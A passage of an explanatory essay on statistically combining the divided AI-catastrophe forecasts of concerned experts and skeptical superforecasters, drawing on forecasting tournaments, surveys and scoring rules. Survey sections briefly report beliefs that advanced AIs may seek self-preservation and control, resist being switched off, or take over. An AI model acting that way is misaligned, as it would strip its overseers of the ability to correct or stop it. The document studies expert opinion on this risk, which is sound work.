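# How to combine the judgments of sharply divided expert camps on AI risk

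## The two camps and the numbers to be combined

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to destroy human civilization or permanently cripple it. Governments and funders still have to decide what to do about that risk, and many want a probability to work from. Statisticians and decision analysts have developed several ways to combine many experts' judgments into one, including holding rounds of anonymous discussion, giving more weight to people with a good record, averaging the answers by formula, and letting people bet. These methods work best when experts differ moderately and for unrelated reasons, but the disagreement on AI risk is sharp and its causes are connected.

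In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups of eleven people to forecast the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks of joint work, the median answer was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If three people say 1%, 2% and 30%, the median is 2%, while the average is 11%. The institute defined "existential catastrophe" as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, meaning a world economy below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or a population below one million, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

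The test case for every method is the pair 20% and 0.12%, with each group treated as a single forecaster. A camp here means forecasters who share a worldview and give broadly similar answers. The 20% group belongs to the concerned camp, whose members often put the risk this century at 10% or more, and the 0.12% group belongs to the skeptical camp, whose members often put it under 1%.

### Who is in the camps

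All eleven concerned participants were specialists in the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by people in the wider effective altruism community, which has long treated AI risk as a priority. Of the eleven skeptics, two were specialists and nine were "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on questions that resolve soon. The term comes from a forecasting contest run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the winning team recruited thousands of volunteers and gave that name to the top 2% each year.

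Skeptics see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect abrupt shifts, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a short piece from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The two camps also disagree about how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI.

The institute recruited these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups (20% versus 0.12%, a factor of about 167) does not measure the spread of opinion in the field.

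*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of the wider field. P(doom) is common shorthand for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. Among well-known researchers, it ranges from effectively zero for the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. To find out why their estimates differ, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews.

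People who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. They also wanted very capable AI sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". The opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

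Field also asked how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to seek things like survival and resources. Those who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. The contrast was sharper on whether we can always turn an AI off. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we can, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some skepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature rather than from rejecting its premises.

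That inference needs care because the correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The influence could also run the other way, since people who find the worry silly have little reason to read about it. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of which contained a warning about technology. Their views hardly changed, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

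About one person in ten replied to the questionnaire, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 respondents reached the last third. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, and every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the averages come from seven people.

Two further limits matter more to someone combining probabilities. Field collected agreement ratings, not probabilities, so the survey provides nothing to average. The correlations between answers are also consistent with two camps without establishing that they exist, since the same correlations would appear if AI researchers were spread along a single spectrum from relaxed to alarmed, with many in the middle.

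### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence that the split persists after debate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and 80 experts chosen by the organisers. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risk. Participants moved through four stages, first forecasting alone and later working in teams. The experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments only in the later stages.

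The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts and offered bonuses for written reasoning that others found convincing. Accuracy is simple to reward when a question resolves soon, but nobody can pay out on human extinction by 2100. For questions reaching past 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more for coming close.

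The headline results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, published in July 2023. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups stood furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. On extinction from AI by 2100, which the tournament defined as AI killing everyone or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, the median AI expert said about 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. (80,000 Hours repeats these two figures as averages; they are medians.)

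The tournament's groups differ on AI by a factor of about eight, and the camps in the running example differ by a factor of 167. The gap is wider in the later project partly because its question also counted a permanent collapse as a catastrophe, but probably more because it grouped people by opinion. The tournament grouped people by credentials, so each group held a mixture of opinions.

Everyone reports medians because forecasts vary so widely within a single group. A reader points out in a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that the median superforecaster gave a 0.0001% chance of AI extinction by 2030, but the highest gave 10%. Because the group had fewer than 100 people, that one forecast raises the arithmetic mean above 0.1%, a thousand times the median.

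Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also gave higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the split on AI comes from different general views of how fragile the world is.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, point out that this would be odd if participants had weighed evidence as probability theory prescribes, because four months of shared arguments should then have brought them closer. They argue that it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their view when they could be proved wrong only in the distant future. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts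 about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence they cite concerns only the worried side and doesn't show whether the superforecasters had better reasons for keeping their estimates. Participants who commented under the institute's announcement pointed to more mundane causes, such as fatigue, anonymous teammates, hastily written notes, and comment threads poorly suited to such a complicated subject. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different set of AI specialists might have given a median well below 3%, or above it. The tournament does show that ignorance of the arguments cannot fully explain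 the disagreement, because the superforecasters who took part had months to read them.

### Probabilities, odds and scores

Comparing the methods requires probabilities, odds and log-odds. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) that measures how strongly someone expects an event. For example, the probability that a fair die shows a six is 1/6. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), so the odds of a six are (1/6)/(5/6), or 0.2. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.61 for the six. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

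Odds make it simple to update on evidence. Suppose researchers observe something that is five times as likely in a world heading for AI catastrophe as in a world that is not. Under the rules of probability, everyone should then multiply their odds by five. The concerned camp goes from odds of 0.25 to 1.25, which is a probability of 56%. The skeptical camp goes from 0.0012 to 0.006, or 0.6%. The concerned camp's probability rises by 36 percentage points and the skeptical camp's by about half a point, but both camps' log-odds rise by 1.61. The camps' original log-odds differ by 5.34, so bringing a skeptic up to the concerned camp's 20% would take evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

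A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events to which she gives 20% should occur. The skeptical camp's figure of 0.12% would be far harder to check this way. An event with that probability happens about once in 833 tries, so it would take thousands of such forecasts to tell a calibrated 0.12% from an overconfident one. A calibrated forecaster can also lack skill. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

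Scoring rules turn a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not", and lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles the number.) The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher, meaning closer to zero, is better. Here is how the two camps would fare:

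| | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 0.12% |
| Odds | 0.25 | 0.0012 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −6.72 |
| Brier score if the catastrophe happens | 0.64 | 0.998 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.04 | 0.0000014 |
| Log score if the catastrophe happens | −1.61 | −6.73 |
| Log score if it does not | −0.22 | −0.0012 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) traces the idea to meteorologists in the 1950s who wanted both honest forecasts and a way to compare forecasters. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q and reports r expects a score of q(1−r)² + (1−q)r². Its slope with respect to r is 2(r−q), which is zero only at r = q, so any other report makes the expected score worse.

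Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the organisers set each person's penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. Someone who believed the risk was 20% and reported r would then expect a penalty of 0.2 + 0.6r, and would do best to report zero.

The choice between the two proper rules matters for tiny probabilities. If a forecaster believes 0.12% but reports a tenth of that, her expected Brier score worsens by about one millionth of a point, so she has almost no reason to get the number right. Her expected log score worsens by about 0.0017, which is still small but more than a thousand times larger. A tournament scored by the Brier rule therefore gives weak evidence on whether someone can tell one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand, a skill needed to estimate a probability as small as the skeptical camp's 0.12%.

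### Why two camps are harder than one divided panel

If five forecasters say 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, their average is 10%, which none of them would find absurd. The average of the two camps' medians, 20% and 0.12%, is nearly the same, at 10.06%, but it is far from the typical view in either camp. It is half the concerned camp's median and 84 times the skeptical camp's. A policymaker who hears only "about 10%" cannot tell which situation produced that number.

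Averaging helps the five forecasters because their errors are partly independent. One has read too much into a recent headline, another has forgotten a relevant precedent, and these errors partly cancel. Members of a camp may also share an error. Suppose each person's forecast, in log-odds, equals the best answer the available evidence supports, plus an error shared by the whole camp, plus a private error. If the shared errors have variance S², the private errors have variance P², and all of them are independent with mean zero, then the mean over two camps of n people each has an error variance of S²/2 + P²/(2n).

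Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term, which is P²/22 with eleven people in each camp and P²/2200 with eleven hundred. The first term stays at S²/2, so for the part of the error that matters most, the 22 participants amount to a sample of two. This is the reason to count each camp once. Counting heads would make the answer depend on who was invited. In Field's survey, about 9% of respondents were safety researchers and 66% were academics, and the same opinions would have produced a different average if Field had invited more safety fellows.

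Even S²/2 is optimistic, because it holds only if the camps' errors scatter around the right answer. If one camp is roughly right and the other badly wrong, the average is wrong as well, and adding members to both camps will not reveal the error.

The 10.06% has one clear meaning, as the probability at which someone should bet if she thinks each camp is equally likely to have the right number. That even split is her own judgment, which neither camp would share. She has little reason so far to favor either camp, since the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 short-run questions covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

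## Checking that the camps are answering the same question

Averaging 20% and 0.12% makes sense only if both numbers are probabilities of the same event. In this case they are, because the Forecasting Research Institute gave both groups the same definition and the same deadline. Anyone who gathers figures from several surveys has no such guarantee, and what looks like a clash of worldviews may come partly from people answering different questions. Five checks catch most of the trouble:

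- Which event does the figure describe? Human extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity and an accident that kills fifty people can all go under the heading of AI risk.
- By when? Some researchers ask about 2050 or 2100, and others set no deadline.
- On what condition? Some forecasts assume that very capable AI exists, or that progress is fast.
- Whom did the researchers ask, and who replied?
- In what form did people answer? The same person may give very different numbers as a percentage and as "one chance in X".

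The gap between camps can change considerably with the definition of catastrophe. The institute also asked its two groups for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptical median 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe. The skeptics' figure is about eight times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe, while the concerned camp's is only 1.6 times its 20%. The skeptics' 0.12% therefore seems to be so low partly because they believe survivors would recover. In log-odds the gap shrinks from 5.34 to 3.84, which is still too wide to attribute to definitions.

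### How much the wording matters

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results three months later. The results are now out of date as a record of opinion, but they are still useful as an experiment because the researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

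| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since the two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors. More likely, respondents found extinction easier to imagine when the question described how it could happen.

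The doubling of the median also exaggerates the effect of the wording. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%. It jumps to 10% once more than half of people answer 10% or more, and here that share rose only from 47% to 51%. The mean, which is a fairer measure of the effect, rose by about a fifth. So two published medians of 5% and 10% can come from groups whose opinions are almost the same.

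In another question, everyone in the survey had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, little more than half the 16.2% in the table. Logically, one would expect a higher figure, because assuming that such machines exist removes one reason for a low answer and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Seeing the good outcomes listed may have reminded people to leave room for them.

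Forecasts of timing moved even more. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of outdoing them in every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They note that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver.

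The form of the answer matters most for tiny probabilities. In a related experiment by the institute behind the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had to reply in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that this undermines her results. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) argues that a person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

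Her argument holds for the median of her own survey, but it helps less when comparing camps, because superforecasters are used to working with small fractions and many specialists are not. Before reading much into the gap between 0.38% and 3%, or between 0.12% and 20%, it is worth checking whether everyone answered in the same format and saw the same examples.

### Who replied

About 15% of the people AI Impacts could reach took part. Grace considers this respectable, since another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. A common worry is that people alarmed about AI are more likely to reply, so the researchers described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and paid $50 for each completed questionnaire. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up.

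Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so worried enthusiasts cannot be the cause of the headline figure. But, as the table shows, a median at a round number is hard to move, and a surplus of worried respondents would raise the mean first. Some of the bias also lowers the estimates, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and had higher medians for extinction.

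No newer figures have replaced these. Grace wrote in October 2025 that a 2024 survey was complete and its results were coming soon, but in May 2026 the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from it.

Another difficulty is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists anchoring, framing effects and selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and recommends returning to the same people as a partial remedy. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gets a new set of questions every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists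 and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Panelists see the rule for deciding each outcome before they forecast, and on questions that resolve soon enough the institute rewards accuracy with a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Anchoring is still hard to prevent. When the institute asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, it told panelists that the current figure was 2%. The researchers who had produced that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%, and might have answered differently if given the revised figure.

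LEAP has a selection problem too. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered, while employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of those who answered. The institute corrects for this by raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches the invitation list on traits such as age, education and affiliation. Murphy and colleagues report that raking hardly changed their results. That is reassuring about the first three surveys, but they dealt mostly with the pace and uses of AI, and ties to effective altruism are more likely to matter for forecasts of catastrophe. Raking also cannot correct for differences of opinion within a group, such as those between economists who agreed to join and economists who declined.

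### Where the camps part

The panel took up catastrophe in its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. It asked how likely AI was to cause one in two different worlds. In the slow world AI is by 2030 a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid world it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

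| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panelists estimated the chance of a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about harm on this scale, though in the 2022 tournament their median forecast for extinction from AI was about an eighth of the AI experts'.

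Superforecasters do not seem to expect weaker AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as an affordable system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

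The two groups are close on how capable AI will become and on whether it will do serious damage, so their main disagreement is over whether that damage would lead to catastrophe. Panelists' written reasons support this, since some expected early disasters to push governments into protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who thinks this way can consistently give a high probability to an accident that kills fifty people and a tiny one to extinction, because they expect the accident to help prevent extinction.

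Comparing each camp's forecasts of a smaller harm and of existential catastrophe can show where they disagree. Suppose both camps gave 70% to a harm event this century, and that every existential catastrophe would also count as one. The concerned camp's 20% forecast of existential catastrophe then implies a 29% chance that a world with a harm event ends in existential catastrophe (0.20/0.70). The skeptical camp's 0.12% implies 0.17%. The ratio is still 167, so agreement on the smaller event doesn't narrow the gap. But a policymaker would then know to ask the camps whether institutions react to disasters and whether an AI failure can unfold faster than institutions react.

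The inference has weak points. LEAP's experts were chosen for prominence in four fields and are a different group from the tournament's AI specialists. Their forecasts are from 2026, while the tournament's are from 2022. The two figures, 62% and 70%, are also close.

### Turning slow and rapid into one number

The figures of 2% and 10% are conditional, and neither of the camps' figures is. To compare them, a forecaster has to weight each conditional risk by the chance of the world it belongs to:

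overall risk = w × (risk if rapid) + (1 − w) × (risk if slow)

Here w is the chance of rapid progress, and the formula leaves out anything between the two worlds for simplicity. With the median expert's numbers for 2100, the overall risk is 2% + 8% × w. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets 2.8%, and someone who gives it 90% gets 9.2%. These two people agree on how dangerous each world is, but their forecasts differ by more than a factor of three.

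LEAP seemed to have supplied the weights. In the first version of its report, released in November 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, those weights give an overall risk between 3.8% and 7.8%.

The weights were panelists' forecasts of what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and another member, who writes as titotal, worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

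Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they have lived through. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used, her best answer is the average share she expects to choose "rapid", which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. If she answered 23% with the same expectations of the panel, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Her best answer would always match her own probability only if she expected the panel to be unanimous and right.

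Reversing the calculation for the whole panel can't correct the results, because some panelists misread the question. One superforecaster said publicly that he had misread it. The description of the three scenarios was three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end, and the institute's own staff had described the answers in two different ways.

The institute corrected the wording. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the question, arguing that people will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the panel's vote will be on record, so the institute can score forecasts of it. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that it is useful to hear what a stubborn panelist expects his colleagues to conclude.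 These are fair reasons for asking the question, but they don't justify using the answer as a weight. titotal recommends asking each panelist directly for the chance of each scenario and adding questions that the institute can score. The error affected one question of eighteen and, in Karger's view, none of the report's main findings, but that question matters most to anyone who wants an overall risk figure.

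Direct answers about speed would make it possible to split a gap into parts. The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce the two camps' medians:

| | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 60% | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe if rapid | 30% | 0.75% |
| Existential catastrophe if slow | 5% | 0.05% |
| Overall | 20% | 0.12% |

If the skeptics adopted the concerned camp's view of speed and kept their other beliefs, their overall risk would be 0.6 × 0.75% + 0.4 × 0.05%, or 0.47%, and the gap between the camps would fall from a factor of 167 to about 43. If instead the concerned camp adopted the skeptics' view of speed, its figure would fall to 7.5% and the gap to about 63. In this example, the disagreement about speed accounts for a factor of roughly three or four. The rest comes from what each camp expects to happen at a given speed.

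If two people agree on the risk in a rapid world and in a slow one, and disagree only about how likely each world is, their overall estimates can differ by no more than the ratio between the two risks. For the median expert in LEAP, that ratio is 5 by 2100, so two people who share that expert's view of each world could differ by at most a factor of 5, far less than 167.

Each person's overall risk has to be calculated before any pooling, because multiplying medians generally doesn't give the median overall risk. Suppose three forecasters give rapid progress a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, put the risk in a rapid world at 30%, 2% and 10% respectively, and see no risk in a slow one. Their overall risks are 3%, 1% and 9%, with a median of 3%. Multiplying the median chance of rapid progress (50%) by the median risk (10%) gives 5%, which none of them believes. LEAP's conditions describe progress only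 up to 2030. A world that is slow until then may speed up in the 2040s, so the 2% risk for 2100 in the slow scenario already includes some risk from later rapid progress.

### Signs that a pooled figure mixes different events

The simplest test is to group the forecasts by question before grouping them by forecaster. If forecasts for the same question are much closer together than the forecasts as a whole, part of the spread comes from differences between the questions. It also helps to look for impossible orderings, where a narrow event has a higher probability than a wider one that contains it, as happened with loss of control in the AI Impacts survey.

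Experts can also seem to agree when they are answering different questions. The 2022 tournament's 3% is for extinction by 2100, AI Impacts' 5% is for extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline, and LEAP's 2% to 10% is for the death of a tenth of humanity. Listed together as estimates of AI catastrophe, these figures might appear to cluster around 5%. But someone who gives 3% to extinction disagrees sharply with someone who gives 3% to the death of a tenth of humanity, since most catastrophes of the second kind would leave billions alive.

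Round thresholds can lead to the same mistake. LEAP counted damage of at least $100 billion as a "harm event", while a Delphi study of 272 experts counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. Deadlines need as much care, particularly with these two camps, whose views are much closer over a thousand years than over one century.

Old and new forecasts of the same event can also differ because the world has changed. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Pooling a superforecaster's answer from 2022 with an expert's from 2026 therefore treats change over time as disagreement between camps.

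Some percentages are the share of people who agree with a statement, not the probability of an event. In the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Each person who agreed may have taken "plausibly" to mean one chance in three or one in a thousand.

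## Finding out what divides the camps: adversarial collaboration

The two groups that gave 20% and 0.12% answered the same question, so the gap must come from what they believe. Sharing facts should bring their forecasts closer together if the camps know different facts, but it will change little if they start from different assumptions about how the world works. In that case, whoever combines the forecasts must decide how much weight each set of assumptions deserves. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project tried to find out what divides the camps.

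### From joint experiments to joint forecasts

The project used adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed because scientists who attack each other's work in journals rarely settle anything. Opponents design a decisive test together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*) and agree beforehand what each result would mean. Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig published an early example in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They tested whether people still judge two things together to be likelier than one of them alone when asked about numbers of people instead of chances. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), a template for such projects, cites later ones on theories of consciousness, loss aversion and envy.

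Opponents seldom give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several said the work had shown when each side's intuition holds. An adversarial collaboration on AI risk that ended without agreement would therefore not be unusual.

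No experiment can settle a forecast for 2100, so the institute asked the two groups to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would shift a person's view on the main question. Nearly all had to resolve by 2030. Participants said in advance how much each outcome would change their view, much as Kahneman's opponents agreed beforehand how to read a result.

### The 2023 project

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The team drew the eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament, choosing people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the concerned side, they wanted people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They first followed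 up recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then looked for more AI safety researchers and for generalists from research groups such as Epoch.

The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays on advanced AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, and the rest of the debate took place on a private forum. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each. It paid participants by the hour. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median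 concerned participant 31.

| Chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, partly for reasons that had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Another now thought AI was more likely to take over without killing everyone, which is a different bad outcome but not a smaller danger. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a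 typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

The spread within the groups is a reason not to treat a camp as one person. The most worried skeptic ended at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so the two groups' ranges almost meet. The highest and lowest skeptics differ by a factor of 20,000, or about 9.9 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 between the two groups' medians.

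### Whether the camps understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The participants might have misunderstood each other or not engaged enough, or they might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, about what would happen in the longer run, or about matters much wider than AI.

They found little evidence that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. At the end they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For example, both groups wrote that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

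When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out a notable gap in the lists. The skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. Listing someone's arguments is also a modest test of understanding, since students can do it for philosophers whose reasoning they have never found persuasive. The report calls its evidence moderate in the body and strong in the conclusion, and moderate seems the better word.

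### Value of information

To compare possible cruxes, the institute needed a measure of how much each would matter. Here U is the main question, whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C is a possible crux. C is useful to someone if it has a fair chance of happening and would change their forecast of U a lot. An event that would sharply raise a skeptic's forecast but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening isn't very useful, because she will almost certainly learn nothing from it.

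The value of information, or VOI, is the improvement in log score on U that someone expects from learning how C turns out. The calculation uses a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much worse a person's expected log score would be if she reported q when her true probability was p:

KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

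P(U|C) means the probability of U if C happens. The institute used logarithms to base 10, but the base doesn't affect comparisons between questions.

Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and has a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's risk estimate drops to 6.2%. The institute asked only for that figure and worked out the other one, because the two must average to the original forecast: (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%)/0.8 = 29.7%. The divergence is 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it does not, so

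VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

A perfect oracle, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, has the largest possible VOI. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, the oracle's VOI is 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5% of an oracle. This is typical of the concerned group, where the median participant's best question was worth 5.3% of an oracle. For the skeptics the figure was 9.5%, though an oracle is worth far less to someone who is already nearly certain of the answer.

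The table shows median answers for five of the 37 questions. Because the medians come from different people, the rows do not average back exactly to 25% and 0.10%.

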